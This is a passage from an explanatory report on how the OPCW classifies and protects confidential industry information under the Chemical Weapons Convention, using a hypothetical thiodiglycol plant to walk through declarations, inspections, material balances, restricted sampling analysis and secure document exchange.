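| OPCW Highly Protected | Would cause serious damage to the treaty or its aims, or to those interests in terms of national security or commercial secrecy | Process flow diagrams; photographs and plans of a site; process settings; detailed customer lists with quantities sold; samples and their analysis |

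The prefix "OPCW" distinguishes these labels from national ones, since a government may already use a word like "restricted" for its own documents.

The policy sets no sum of money or other measure to separate substantial damage from serious damage. The tests also differ in how certain the damage must be. Information is Protected if disclosing it could cause substantial damage, and Highly Protected if disclosing it would cause serious damage. The examples will probably be more help to an official marking a company's papers. They often distinguish by level of detail, so a general account of a firm's sales is Protected but a list of its customers and what each one bought is Highly Protected.

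Declarations appear among the examples at all three levels. A large producer of a common chemical may lose little if a rival learns its annual output, but a small firm with one product may lose a lot. The government that files the declaration chooses the level, and it may depart from the examples when classifying any other information it supplies.

### Who applies the mark

The government that supplies information to the OPCW classifies it. On the declaration forms, it classifies each field separately by entering R for Restricted, P for Protected, H for Highly Protected or U for unclassified in a column beside the data. A plant's address can therefore be unclassified while its tonnage is Protected.

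Whoever writes a Secretariat document gives it a provisional classification level, and the Director-General or a delegate makes the final decision. If the document draws on confidential material, it normally takes at least the level of its most sensitive source. It may need a higher one, because facts such as a plant's output and its raw material purchases can reveal more together than separately.

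A document carries the highest classification level of anything in it. Authors can mark individual paragraphs so that the less sensitive parts are easier to share. The 2005 amendments added the option of moving all the confidential material into an annex (OPCW, 2005).

How the OPCW treats unmarked information depends on how it received it. If a government sends a document that looks confidential but has no mark, the Secretariat must give it a provisional classification level and promptly ask the government to confirm, change or remove it. A special confidentiality unit checked incoming documents until 2005, when amendments gave that job to whichever unit receives the document, with help from the Office of Confidentiality and Security.

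During an inspection, staff treat sensitive information as Highly Protected unless the host government specifies another level, so a diagram that an official forgets to mark is still protected. But if a government leaves the confidentiality column blank on a declaration form, the data is unclassified under the OPCW handbook unless a covering letter or a note at the top or bottom of the form indicates otherwise. An official who forgets to mark a tonnage figure may therefore leave it without the protection it needs. The handbook is not binding, and the policy's rule on information that appears confidential should still cover an obvious mistake. Staff who see a form with some fields marked and others blank could easily take the blanks as deliberate, though.

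Some of the most sensitive papers never get an OPCW classification. If a diagram stays locked up at the plant and inspectors consult it only there, the Secretariat does not classify it, but the inspectors must protect it as if it were Highly Protected. The policy recommends that facility agreements specify the level of such papers in advance as far as possible.

### The company's position

A company cannot classify information under the treaty, and only the government's classification counts in The Hague. If the manager of the thiodiglycol plant considers its output figure highly sensitive, the manager has to make that case to the National Authority before it files the declaration. During an inspection, the manager has to tell the officials on the host team, who can set an initial level that takes effect at once.

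If the National Authority disagrees with the classification a company requests, the company cannot appeal to the OPCW to raise the level. The final Annex still does not mention companies' requests, a gap Greco noticed in the 1991 draft. National law can fill this gap by requiring officials to follow a company's wishes, but the treaty does not oblige any country to pass such a law.

Governments usually want to protect their own industries, so in most cases the arrangement probably serves companies well. A company also gains from having a government behind it, because the OPCW has to answer to a member country if something goes wrong. But a government's interests can differ from a company's. A National Authority that wants less paperwork may prefer a low classification, and one that has military secrets at the same site may insist on a high one. A company with plants in several countries depends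 on several governments, which may classify the same process differently even though they apply the same criteria.

### How long a classification lasts

A classification lasts indefinitely unless the government sets a time limit when it supplies the information, so a customer list from 1998 could still be Highly Protected even if it is no longer sensitive. The Director-General may from time to time ask governments to agree to declassify old records.

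Lowering the classification level of information requires written consent from the government that supplied it, even after the Secretariat has copied the information into a document of its own. Other governments that have received the information can ask for a change, as can Secretariat staff ranked branch head or above, but they must show a clear operational need. If the supplying government asks, the OPCW makes the change, though the Director-General may first discuss the consequences with it.

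The Annex requires the classification system to protect the rights of the countries that provide information, and the rule that only the providing country can lower a classification level does so directly. If the Secretariat or another government could lower a level, no National Authority could assure a company that its secrets would stay as well protected as when they left the country. But the rule also means that nobody else can correct a level that was too high from the start.

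The OPCW can publish information that refers to a particular country only if that country has requested or agreed to it, even if the information has been declassified or was never confidential. It does not need consent to publish general material that does not relate specifically to any one country, such as summaries of its verification work. The OPCW therefore could not publish the thiodiglycol plant's address, although it is marked U on the form, unless the government agreed.

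### Who may read classified information

A document's level determines how strictly people must protect it. For example, each person needs written authorisation for access to Highly Protected material. Who may read a document depends on need to know, and rank does not give any member of the Secretariat a right to see confidential information. An official whose job is to check the thiodiglycol plant's declaration can read it even if it is Highly Protected, while a more senior colleague who works on something else cannot read even a Restricted declaration.

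Governments automatically have a need to know some information. Under the Annex, the OPCW must routinely give each State Party the data, whatever its classification level, that it needs to be assured that the others are complying. This includes all the declarations that countries file on their weapons and industries, as well as general reports on the results of verification. Without this data, governments would have to rely on the Secretariat's assurance that other countries were obeying the treaty.

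So even the highest classification level would not keep the thiodiglycol plant's declaration from the other 192 member governments, some of which have their own thiodiglycol producers. The level only obliges those governments to protect the declaration, normally at least as well as they protect their own comparable information.

The data in declarations is therefore protected mainly by how little the forms require. They identify types of product by code, and OCPF and Schedule 3 sites report their production in ranges, as the CMA had wanted. Schedule 2 sites such as the thiodiglycol plant must declare actual quantities, so they reveal more. The Annex does not list reports on individual inspections among the documents for routine distribution. When the Secretariat sends one to another government, it must first remove or blur sensitive details if necessary.

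### Classifying four items from one plant

Suppose inspectors have visited the thiodiglycol plant and its government now has to classify the annual declaration, a reactor diagram, a customer list and a sample that a laboratory has analysed.

Protected would be a reasonable level for the declaration. A competitor could use the 52-tonne figure to estimate the plant's market share and decide whether to undercut it, which may cause substantial damage. But the figure would not help anyone copy the process, so Highly Protected seems excessive. The government could leave the site's name and address unclassified if the company publishes them, but the declaration as a whole would still be Protected because of the tonnage.

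The reactor diagram should be Highly Protected. The policy lists process flow diagrams as an example of that category, and this one shows how the plant makes thiodiglycol so cheaply. A competitor who had it could avoid years of development work. The safest course is to keep the diagram at the plant and let inspectors study it there. A short description of the process without temperatures or pressures would be closer to unpublished technical information, which the policy gives as an example of Protected material.

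The customer list is also Highly Protected if it contains names and quantities, because a competitor could use it to offer each buyer a lower price. The inspectors mainly need the total. A statement that the plant sold 50 tonnes to ink and dye makers is general commercial information, which the policy treats as Protected. Under the minimum-information rule, inspectors who have checked the list on site should not need to take a copy.

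The sample and the laboratory's results both count as Highly Protected, largely because the sample may contain other substances, such as traces of a catalyst or another product, that could reveal things inspectors had no reason to learn. The conclusion that the sample contained no Schedule 1 chemicals reveals none of this, and it can go into the inspection report. Inspection reports are normally Protected, but a document that draws on Highly Protected results would ordinarily be Highly Protected too. The government would have to agree that the conclusion alone is less sensitive.

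### Too much secrecy

Officials have reasons to choose a classification level that is too high. A leak could damage a company and embarrass the government. A higher level adds little work for the officials' own office, because the Secretariat has to do most of the extra registering, storing and tracking of documents.

OPCW's *Aplicación en 2009 del régimen por el que se rige el manejo* (2010) is the Spanish version of an annual report on confidentiality. In it, the Director-General thanked governments for sending fewer classified documents and pages in recent years and asked them to reduce the number further, because handling and protecting such material took considerable resources.

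In 2009 the Secretariat received 985 documents related to verification, totalling 19,004 pages. About 40 per cent of the documents were classified, but these contained 85 per cent of the pages. Highly Protected documents alone contained 44 per cent, more than any other level. Classified documents' share of pages was higher in 2009 than over the whole period from the treaty's entry into force to the end of that year, when it was 77 per cent, even though the Director-General was praising governments for classifying less.

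These figures suggest that governments classified generously, but they do not show how many of the classifications were unjustified. They cover verification as a whole, including military sites, where disclosure is more likely to cause serious damage. Highly Protected documents averaged 58 pages and unclassified ones only five. Since one sensitive figure can raise the level of a whole declaration, many Highly Protected pages may have contained little secret information. Measuring over-classification would require comparing the levels with the contents, and the people best placed to do that are not allowed to publish the contents.

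## Preparing for and hosting an inspection

Classification protects information that has already reached the OPCW. A company protects its other confidential information by controlling what inspectors see at the plant, and it must do so without making them suspect it is hiding a weapons programme. Suppose the invented thiodiglycol plant is in the United States and the OPCW has just selected it for a routine inspection.

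### Notice, consent and arrival

The State Department notifies the plant in writing once it hears from the OPCW. BIS writes at the same time to ask whether the company consents to the inspection and whether it wants the host team (the government officials who escort the inspectors) to come early and help it prepare. If the company refuses consent, the host team applies for an administrative warrant.

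Inspectors may reach a Schedule 2 site 48 hours after the OPCW gives notice, so the company needs to know quickly who is in charge. British officials usually telephone the person who filed the declaration, and after several years that person may have left. UKNA advises companies to appoint a liaison officer and keep a contingency plan.

The inspection team normally has two to four members. The British government must have accepted each of them to work in the country, but a company cannot veto an inspector. If it distrusts one, it can only raise this with the government.

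The inspectors bring a mandate signed by the Director-General, which states the aims of the visit and names the team. At the airport, British officials open the mandate and check the team's equipment, which travels in sealed bags, against the OPCW's list of approved items. The check also protects secrets, because an unapproved camera or sensor could record things unrelated to the treaty. The officials must then get the team to the plant within 12 hours of its arrival in the country.

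### Preparing the site with the host team

Much of the preparation consists of deciding what is secret. In the United States, "the burden of identifying CBI [confidential business information] rests with the facility", according to BIS, and the host team treats information as confidential only if the company has pointed it out. If the manager of the thiodiglycol plant forgets to mention a new catalyst, the host team has no reason to steer the inspectors away from it.

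The company should also check its declaration against its records before the inspectors do. The host team can help sort the records, prepare the opening briefing and plan the tour. It may spot a mistake the staff overlooked, which the company can then explain at the start instead of defending later.

Another early task is to establish where the declared site ends, because inspectors may ask for access to all of it. American rules define a site mainly by who controls its operations, so its boundary need not follow the fence. BIS's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* tells companies to have official documents ready to support the boundary they claim.

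If another company runs a medicines unit inside the same fence as the thiodiglycol plant, and the declaration names the whole complex, the inspectors may arrive expecting to see the medicines unit too. BIS recommends giving the declared area its own name so that the inspectors know about the boundary before they set out.

### Facility agreements

A facility agreement settles many of these questions before notice of an inspection arrives. India's National Authority's *Chemical Industry Inspections*, a training manual for escort officers, describes an agreement that follows an OPCW model and sets the limits of access, the frequency and intensity of inspections, and the detailed procedures. India has these agreements for Schedule 2 sites but not for Schedule 3 or OCPF sites.

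The government negotiates the agreement with the OPCW. Under the OPCW policy on confidentiality, consultations during the negotiations should include the company and establish how much access each inspector will have and how the team will treat confidential information. An agreement for the thiodiglycol plant could list the reactor, storage tanks and waste system as areas to inspect, name the points where staff may take samples, and require the reactor diagram to stay in a sealed cabinet at the site.

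An agreement is especially useful because inspections are years apart. A new manager who has never met an inspector can read what their predecessor accepted. The host team can also cite the agreement if inspectors ask for more. But a plant changes between visits, and an agreement that describes old equipment will not settle a dispute about a new production line.

Without an agreement, the inspectors and the host team have to negotiate on the spot. At an OCPF site, a long argument over one building could use up much of the 24 hours allowed.

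### The briefing and the first tour

At the plant, a company representative first gives a pre-inspection briefing, which may last up to three hours and does not count towards the inspection time. UKNA finds that one hour is usually enough. The inspectors want a map, a history of the plant, the basis of its declaration, the location of each declared activity, the safety rules and a list of any other scheduled chemicals on site.

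The company may leave out anything the inspectors do not need. At the thiodiglycol plant, the speaker could show a diagram with boxes for raw materials, reaction, purification and storage, but omit temperatures, pressures and the catalyst. The speaker should also say which areas contain trade secrets and propose how to inspect them, because inspectors can plan around a restriction more easily if they know about it beforehand.

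A poor briefing can make the rest of the visit harder. If the speaker forgets to mention a disused reactor and the inspectors find it later, the omission may look like concealment. A careless speaker may also reveal too much. Sales staff are a poor choice for this reason, because they are used to presenting a company's technical strengths to visitors.

The inspectors also need a lockable room. In Britain they lock and seal it whenever they leave, which protects their equipment and the papers the company has lent them. If plant staff need to enter the room because of a fire or a security problem, they should tell the British escorts as soon as possible.

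The inspectors then take a general tour, which American officials call a "windshield" tour. It should cover every part of the declared site, including plants that are not subject to declaration, and a guide should explain what each building is for. BIS advises companies to plan the route with the host team so that it avoids sensitive areas and information. The inspectors use the tour to decide where to look more closely, then discuss an inspection plan with the company and its escorts. British officials report that the plan rarely changes once the inspection has begun.

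### What inspectors look for in the plant

At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors follow the chemical through the plant. The Indian manual lists the areas where raw materials arrive, the feed lines, the outside of the reaction vessels, the control equipment, the pipes to storage, and the places where the plant handles waste and substandard product. Inspectors do not operate equipment, but they may ask to watch staff take a sample or measure stock.

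The inspectors also look for signs that the plant could be making a Schedule 1 chemical. Armed guards, guard dogs, gas detectors, emergency shelters, blast protection and corrosion-resistant equipment can all prompt questions. Many ordinary American plants have some of these for safety, security or regulatory reasons. BIS therefore suggests that companies raise the subject themselves, point out which signs are absent and explain any that are present.

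Inspectors may ask about matters close to a plant's most valuable knowledge. UKNA tells Schedule 2 firms to expect questions about a declared plant's operating temperature and pressure ranges and the size and materials of its reactors. West German officials kept reaction conditions hidden when they ran a trial inspection in 1989. A sensible compromise is to give inspectors wide ranges for temperature and pressure, which help them judge what the equipment could make, but withhold the exact settings that give the plant its high yield.

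British and American officials recommend much the same protective measures. The table shows how the thiodiglycol plant might use them.

| Measure | Use at the thiodiglycol plant | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Redacting records | Cover prices and customers' names on delivery notes, but leave dates and weights | Inspectors may need the hidden details if the weights do not add up |
| Removing papers | Clear research notes from offices along the route | Works only for papers unrelated to the inspection |
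| Covering equipment | Put a sheet over a new machine that does not handle thiodiglycol | The sheet draws attention to the machine |
| Leaving an item uncovered without comment ("hide in place") | Leave an unusual mixer among ordinary ones | An expert may recognise it |
| Planning routes | Reach the waste treatment area without passing the pilot plant | Inspectors can still ask to see the pilot plant |
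| Logging off computers | Switch off control room screens that show process settings | Inspectors may want to see how the controls work |
| Admitting fewer inspectors | Let one inspector into the pilot plant | The others must rely on a colleague's account |
| Letting inspectors choose at random | Let them pick a few files, then edit out unrelated secrets | They may miss a problem in the files they did not choose |

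Using too many of these measures makes an inspection less convincing. UKNA warns that routine use will raise suspicions and lead inspectors to ask for more information, so a plant that covers half its equipment may reveal more than a plant that covers one machine.

### When the company refuses access

A government that refuses a request from inspectors in order to protect secrets must still demonstrate compliance, so it has to find another way to answer their question. The Verification Annex makes this duty explicit for challenge inspections, requiring a government that gives less than full access to make every reasonable effort to clear up the suspicion by other means.

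The duty is less specific in routine inspections, but escorts can use the rules for challenge inspections as a guide. When a Schedule 2 site has no facility agreement and inspectors ask to go beyond the usual areas, India's National Authority tells its officers to consider the request in light of the model agreement and the managed access rules for challenge inspections.

Suppose the inspectors at the thiodiglycol plant want to enter the pilot plant, where the company is developing a new dye ingredient, to check whether anyone is making a Schedule 1 chemical there. The manager could offer a list of the chemicals on site. If that is not enough, one inspector could enter after staff have covered the new equipment, or staff could take a sample of the pilot plant's waste. Each option would let the inspectors check for Schedule 1 chemicals without learning how the company makes the ingredient.

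If the inspectors reject all of these offers, they can record the matter as unresolved, and in a serious case the OPCW may treat it as an uncertainty about the country's compliance. The company has some bargaining power at the start, because the inspectors must consider its proposals, but less at the end, because its government will want to avoid a bad report.

Inspectors can also carry secrets away by accident, for example in dust on their clothes or residue in a measuring device. The OPCW policy lists precautions that range from changing clothes and cleaning equipment to sending a device under joint seal to the Secretariat for decontamination. As a last resort, the inspectors may have to leave the device at the plant. These steps must not delay the inspection.

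### Checking the records

After the plant walk, the inspectors review the records behind the declaration. BIS advises Schedule 2 companies to arrange their records so that inspectors can move quickly from the annual total to the summary sheets and then to the record of a single batch. The inspectors usually select some batch records to check the totals. The company can cover the recipe and process settings on these records as long as the batch number, date and weight remain visible.

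The main task is the material balance. BIS suggests this equation for production:

opening stock + amount produced = transfers + closing stock

Suppose the thiodiglycol plant began the year with 4 tonnes, produced 52, shipped 50 and had 6 left:

4 + 52 = 50 + 6

Both sides come to 56 tonnes, so the books balance. Suppose the inspectors read the tank gauges and year-end stock sheet and find that the plant had only 5.6 tonnes left. The right side falls to 55.6 tonnes, leaving 0.4 tonnes, or about 0.7 per cent of the material, unaccounted for. The equation has no term for waste, so even an ordinary loss shows up as a gap. BIS expects companies to explain any gap and gives no threshold below which they can ignore it.

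The causes that BIS lists include waste, reblending, calculation errors and material left behind in drums or tank wagons. The plant might account for its 400 kilograms as follows:

- It sent 250 kilograms of substandard product to an incinerator, and has the waste contractor's receipt.
- Another 100 kilograms stayed in the containers that move product around the site, and cleaning records show the weight that staff washed out.
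- It mixed 50 kilograms of faulty product into a later batch and counted it twice as production, as the two batch records show.

The corrected production figure is 51.95 tonnes, and the losses belong on the right side:

4 + 51.95 = 50 + 0.25 + 0.10 + 5.6

Both sides now come to 55.95 tonnes. The plant may still have to correct its declaration, because it reported more production than it achieved.

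The incinerator receipt is the strongest evidence for the three explanations because it comes from another company, whereas the plant wrote the cleaning and batch records itself. A plant that had diverted 100 kilograms could claim to have washed it down the drain. Inspectors can compare the claimed loss with other years, since they ask for a balance covering the three previous calendar years and the current year to date. One year's closing stock is the next year's opening stock, so a false or mistaken figure should also make the following year's balance wrong.

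A company could hide some of its production and still make the equation balance by omitting the matching shipments from its records too. Purchases of raw materials provide a check, because a company that bought enough to make 60 tonnes would have to explain why it recorded only 52. The purchase records also reveal the plant's yield, so the company could let inspectors read them on site but not copy them, which would hinder the inspectors little. American practice already requires inspectors to return everything they have reviewed, unless the company agrees otherwise.

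BIS also publishes an equation for plants that consume a Schedule 2 chemical, and it contains an apparent mistake:

opening stock + amount consumed = amount consumed + closing stock

The amount consumed cancels out, so the equation balances only if the stock has not changed. If a customer of the thiodiglycol plant starts the year with 1 tonne, buys 12, converts 11 into dye and has 2 left, its books are correct, but the equation gives 12 tonnes on the left and 13 on the right. BIS probably meant the first "amount consumed" to be the amount received. With that change, both sides come to 13.

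Officials also disagree about what Schedule 3 sites have to show. BIS says these sites don't need a material balance and that spot checks of production logs, maintenance records and utility reports should be enough to confirm the declared range. UKNA tells British Schedule 3 sites to expect a balance. Since the same international inspectors visit both countries, an American company would be wise to have the figures ready.

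### Taking samples

Chemical analysis can show what is actually in a plant's pipes, whereas records are only the plant's own account of what it made. Blum and Mamidanna (2014), in *Analytical chemistry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, call analysis the only way to gather factual evidence that relevant chemicals are present or absent. Both worked in the OPCW's laboratory and may have favoured their own field, but records cannot rule out the presence of an unrecorded chemical.

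Inspectors nevertheless sample at few industrial sites. Under the treaty, sampling "shall" take place at Schedule 2 sites and "may" take place at Schedule 3 sites, according to OPCW's *Chemical Analysis in the Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*. BIS reported in a June 2006 bulletin that inspectors had sampled only a few times at Schedule 2 sites, at the request of the country concerned, and never at Schedule 3 or OCPF sites. The following month, the OPCW began an 18-month trial of sampling at Schedule 2 sites.

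According to an OPCW laboratory poster from about 2014, there were eight to ten sampling missions a year. Even if all were at industrial sites, they would have made up only about 4 per cent of the 241 industry inspections usual each year at the time. UKNA still describes sampling as occasional, mainly at Schedule 2 sites. Sampling has therefore not become a standard part of Schedule 2 inspections, despite the word "shall" in the treaty.

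When inspectors ask for a sample, the plant's staff normally take it while the inspectors and host team watch. They use the sampling points named in the facility agreement or, if there is no agreement, the plant's existing ones. In the American procedure, the inspectors divide each sample into eight parts. Two are for analysis on site, the host team keeps one, the inspectors and host team jointly hold another, and four are kept in reserve for outside laboratories.

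The usual instrument combines a gas chromatograph, which separates the chemicals in a mixture, with a mass spectrometer, which breaks up their molecules and measures the masses of the fragments. To identify the chemicals, a computer compares the resulting patterns, or spectra, with a library of known ones. The OPCW's portable instrument can detect scheduled chemicals at 1 to 10 parts per million, but it shows only whether they are present, not in what amount.

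Without restrictions, an analyst could use commercial libraries to identify many of the plant's other chemicals, including a secret additive. The inspectors therefore use AMDIS, software developed by the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology. In the restricted, or "blinded", procedure, the software compares the sample only with the OPCW's own library and displays only the chemicals the inspectors are looking for. It counts a chemical as identified if the match exceeds 80 per cent.

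Suppose staff at the thiodiglycol plant sample a waste pipe that contains thiodiglycol, a solvent and the secret catalyst. If the inspectors have agreed to look only for undeclared scheduled chemicals, the screen should show neither the solvent nor the catalyst, but it would show sulfur mustard if the sample contained a detectable amount.

The restriction applies only to what the software displays. The instrument has already recorded the whole mixture in a data file, so the company also has to be sure that the file does not leave the site. British officials check at the end of an inspection that the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives. The company can ask for any unused sample back.

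Restricted analysis makes verification harder. OPCW chemists complained on the poster that it may prevent them from fully identifying what is in a sample. If the software reports a banned chemical that is not there, the analyst may need to identify the other ingredients to find the cause of the false positive. The library is also incomplete. It held data on about 5,000 chemicals in 2014, while one entry in Schedule 2 alone covers an unlimited number of related chemicals. A search that reports only library chemicals could miss a scheduled chemical that is not in the library.

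American officials try to avoid surprises by asking the company to test a sample from the same point first, with only the host team present. This test can reveal a false positive before the inspectors see a result. It also warns the company of a real problem, although the inspectors still analyse a sample that they watched the staff take. Sampling also makes the visit more burdensome. The British guide asks for about 20 square metres of laboratory space, and a team with two extra inspectors may need to leave its instruments running overnight.

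### The findings and the final report

After the inspection, the inspectors draft preliminary findings that describe the site, the records they examined, any differences from the declaration and any unresolved questions. They do not give a pass or fail grade. The host team and the company check the draft for errors, and this is their best opportunity to remove unnecessary detail before the document goes to The Hague.

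The OPCW's form for OCPF sites has spaces for the type of reaction, a description of the process and the plant's technical features. The company can ask the inspectors to write "batch reaction followed by distillation" instead of describing each step. But the government cannot insist on removing a fact that the inspectors consider relevant to compliance after full consultation. If the missing 0.4 tonnes remained unexplained, the inspectors could report the shortfall even though it revealed something about the plant's losses.

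In Britain, the company also has to agree on the report's classification before the inspectors issue it. The leaders of the inspection team and host team then sign two copies, and the company receives its own copy. The inspectors may take away only information that the government has had the chance to copy or has agreed to release. They must return or destroy any other information they gathered, which counts as irrelevant to the inspection.

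The team leader discusses the findings with supervisors in The Hague and may change the report as a result. The OPCW usually sends the final version to the government within about two weeks. The company is not present at the discussions in The Hague, so it should compare the final version with the preliminary findings.

UKNA explains how the OPCW labels differences between a declaration and what the inspectors found. "Gather further information" covers common, small errors such as an outdated company name. An "issue requiring further attention" is more serious, such as an undeclared plant or a badly wrong production figure, and the government may have to submit a corrected declaration. The most serious label is "uncertainty". The plant's 0.4 tonnes would probably lead to a small correction if the plant had the receipts, but missing records for a whole year could produce an uncertainty.

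The American company must also report the cost of the inspection, including staff time, legal fees and lost production, to BIS within 90 days.

### Limits in American law

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which put the treaty into American law, requires officials to obtain a company's consent or a warrant before inspecting. For routine inspections, this requirement answers the constitutional objection that Congress's analysts had discussed in 1993. If a company objects, a judge decides whether inspectors may enter, and the delay could reduce the value of short notice.

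The Act also lets the President refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States on the grounds that it may threaten national security, but UKNA tells British companies that States Parties cannot refuse an OPCW inspection or sampling. Arms control specialists have criticised the American exception because it lets the government under inspection decide whether its own refusal is justified, and because other countries could copy it. If a country with a secret weapons programme claimed the same right, the United States would find it hard to object.

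A third restriction, in section 304(f)(1) of the Act, prohibits sending a sample from an American facility to a laboratory abroad, as BIS summarises it. The treaty requires at least two OPCW-approved laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves a site. In 2006 the United States had exactly two, an Army laboratory in Maryland and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, so it could meet the requirement at home.

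But both laboratories worked for the government whose compliance was in question. Other governments might reasonably doubt a negative result, particularly after a challenge inspection. The arrangement also depends on both laboratories keeping their approval. The OPCW tests its approved laboratories every year, and Blum and Mamidanna explain that a laboratory loses its approval after a single false positive. If either laboratory lost approval, the United States would have to find another approved laboratory within its borders or break either its own law or the treaty's rule.

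The ban on exporting samples clearly benefits companies, because a foreign laboratory could find ingredients in a sample that the restricted software would have hidden. It probably does little harm to routine inspections, since inspectors rarely take samples and normally analyse them on site. The President's power to refuse an inspection could do more damage, because a government would be most tempted to use it at the sites other countries most wanted to inspect.

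### British and Indian practice

Britain receives about ten inspections a year and normally sends two officials and a technical adviser from the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down to escort the inspectors. UKNA also visits newly declared Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites that exceed certain thresholds, so their managers can learn what to expect before the OPCW gives notice of an inspection. British law is more flexible about samples than American law, and UKNA may agree to send one to an outside laboratory if there is no other solution.

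India's National Authority reports in *Verification* that the country had received 383 industry inspections by 18 June 2024, including 22 in 2023. India sends escort officers ahead of the inspectors to help the plant prepare. Refusing, delaying or obstructing an inspection is an offence in India.

India and Britain prepare companies differently for inspections of plants that make unlisted chemicals. India's escort manual describes such an inspection as usually a kind of site tour, with access to records subject to agreement between the inspectors and the host government. The British guide asks these plants to have production records, raw material purchases, process diagrams and operating procedures ready. A British company may therefore finish the paperwork faster, but it has more confidential documents to sort and redact before the inspectors arrive.

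## Storing and sharing the information afterwards

The inspectors leave the thiodiglycol plant with the signed preliminary findings, copies of a few records and their equipment. The reactor diagram stays in its sealed cabinet, and the company has taken back the files it lent them. The company can no longer cover or remove anything, so it must rely on the OPCW's staff to protect its information, and on other governments once the Secretariat shares the information with them.

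### What stays at the plant

Inspectors have to return or destroy any information they are not allowed to take away. Under the OPCW policy on confidentiality, the host government supervises any destruction, and until then an inspector may not share the information even with the rest of the team. An inspector who has copied a catalyst supplier's name from a drum label should therefore hand over the page without showing it to a colleague.

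The same rule covers traces on clothing and instruments. Inspectors can leave personal belongings outside a sensitive area, and they can leave a contaminated part of an instrument, such as a filter, at the plant and take the rest home. The policy warns against abuse of these precautions, which a host could use to deprive a team of its instruments.

Inspectors also remember what they saw. Someone who studied the reactor diagram for an hour will have a fair idea of the process, even though the diagram never left the site.

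Most of the material that does leave goes to the OPCW's headquarters, but the OPCW Confidentiality Annex allows a National Authority to store some of it. National Authorities and plants that hold such material should match the Secretariat's minimum storage standards, but only "to the extent practicable".

### Who at the OPCW may read the report

Every post in the Secretariat has a formal description that specifies how much confidential information its holder needs. Only certain senior officials may grant access, and only to staff they supervise. The Director-General has final authority. For the two higher classification levels, the official must tie the approval to the person's particular duties. For the highest level, the official must also approve each case in writing.

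The Secretariat keeps a register of the staff who regularly see confidential information about each country. It must notify the country's government at least 30 days before a new person gains access. The notice proposing an inspector for work in that country serves the same purpose.

Suppose a newly appointed analyst once worked for a rival thiodiglycol producer. The 30 days' notice would give the U.S. government time to complain, but the Annex does not let it veto the clearance. The company would learn of the appointment only if its government told it.

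Staff receive continuing training in confidentiality, and managers must consider each person's record of protecting information when assessing performance. An inspector who is careless with papers can therefore get a worse assessment even if nothing leaks.

### Secrecy after employment

Two rules in the Annex limit what staff may disclose after they leave. The first forbids the Director-General, inspectors and other staff to disclose confidential information to unauthorised people "even after termination of their functions", with no time limit. The second requires each of them to sign an individual secrecy agreement covering their employment and the following five years.

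Suppose an inspector visits the thiodiglycol plant in 2027 and leaves the OPCW at the end of 2028. The secrecy agreement the inspector signed expires at the end of 2033. If a competitor hires the former inspector as a consultant in 2035 and asks about the reactor, the Annex still forbids the inspector to answer, but the secrecy agreement no longer does.

When the Director-General considers exposing a staff member to prosecution, OPCW policy calls for reviewing that person's secrecy agreement for possible use in legal action. A lawyer would probably rather rely on a document the defendant signed than on a treaty between governments. The duty of confidentiality remains after five years, but it may be harder to enforce.

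Five years is also short compared with the life of some chemical secrets. Rohm and Haas spent longer than that just investigating how a competitor had copied its paint formula. The plant's records are normally classified with no end date, so a process diagram can still be Highly Protected long after the secrecy agreements of the people who studied it have expired. The negotiators could have made the agreements permanent, but they wrote the five-year term into the Annex, so lengthening it would probably mean changing the treaty or asking staff to promise more than the treaty requires.

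### Copies, codes and computers

Secretariat staff must log each person who has had access to a confidential item, with the date and time, so that it is possible to trace who has seen it. For Highly Protected material, the log must also show who has it now.

Copying a Highly Protected document normally requires recorded consent from an authorised senior colleague, who may insist on supervision. Staff number each copy and record who receives it. They return surplus copies to a filing clerk, who files or destroys them and records that too. If a numbered copy of the thiodiglycol report turned up in a competitor's office, investigators could start with the person the Secretariat had issued it to. The log would not help much if that person had read out the figures over the telephone, so the policy also forbids staff to discuss confidential matters where they do not control the surroundings.

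The Secretariat must store information about plants under codes that hide the plants' identity as far as effective verification allows. A stolen page might then show that site 0417 made 52 tonnes of thiodiglycol, without naming the company. The code protects a plant less if only a handful of firms make the same product, because someone in the trade could probably identify the plant from the tonnage alone. Some staff must also be able to match codes to names to compare the report with the declaration.

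Confidential electronic files belong on a classified computer network. The policy requires the Secretariat to let only cleared staff access the network's servers, printers and back-up devices, and to supervise and record repairs. The network must keep users' files separate, and staff must log on and off so that nobody can work under a colleague's name. Auditors must regularly review the record of who opened which confidential file.

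The Secretariat also controls physical access to its building. It registers visitors and staff, including those present outside working hours, and has special entry rules for the archive, the laboratory and the offices that process declarations and inspection reports.

### Sending documents to and from The Hague

For years, governments and the OPCW exchanged confidential papers by hand. In a supplement to its declarations handbook, the OPCW (2008) told governments not to send them by e-mail, post, courier or ordinary fax. An accredited diplomat had to make an appointment and bring the document to a particular room at headquarters, where two staff members checked the diplomat's identity card and gave a signed receipt.

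To collect a document, a diplomat followed the same steps in reverse. If the title was confidential, the Secretariat referred only to "a document" in its fax to the embassy. Each country could collect one copy of each paper that governments discussed in meetings of the OPCW's governing bodies.

This was secure but slow, especially for governments that had to send papers to The Hague by diplomatic pouch. In 2014 the OPCW introduced the Secure Information Exchange System (SIX), which carries encrypted files at any classification level. OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2025) gives the current terms, under which each government may name up to four users. Each user has a public key, which others use to encrypt files for that user, and a private key, which decrypts them and which the user must keep secret.

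To send the thiodiglycol plant's declaration, a user encrypts and signs the file, then uploads it to SIX. The Secretariat becomes responsible for protecting the file once the upload succeeds, and staff confirm by e-mail that they could decrypt it. When the Secretariat sends a file to a government, that responsibility passes to the government at the first successful download. SIX logs every action for use in investigations.

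The operators of SIX acknowledge that it has weak points. The accompanying e-mail is not encrypted, so users must keep secrets out of it. SIX also contains software from outside suppliers that the OPCW does not fully control, and the terms exclude OPCW liability for losses from using the system.

By 21 April 2026, 69 States Parties had registered for the Secure Information Exchange (SIX) system, with 137 users between them, according to OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026). A year earlier there were 67 States Parties and 124 users. Governments had used SIX for 42 of the 72 annual declarations on past activities that the Secretariat had received by 21 April 2026. The remaining 124 States Parties still rely on older methods, so both SIX and those methods have to work.

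A government cannot keep its data off SIX by declining to register, because the 2025 terms allow the Secretariat to send registered governments classified documents containing information from unregistered ones. If the plant's government delivered its declaration by hand because it distrusted electronic transfer, the Secretariat could still send the data electronically to registered governments.

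### Outside laboratories

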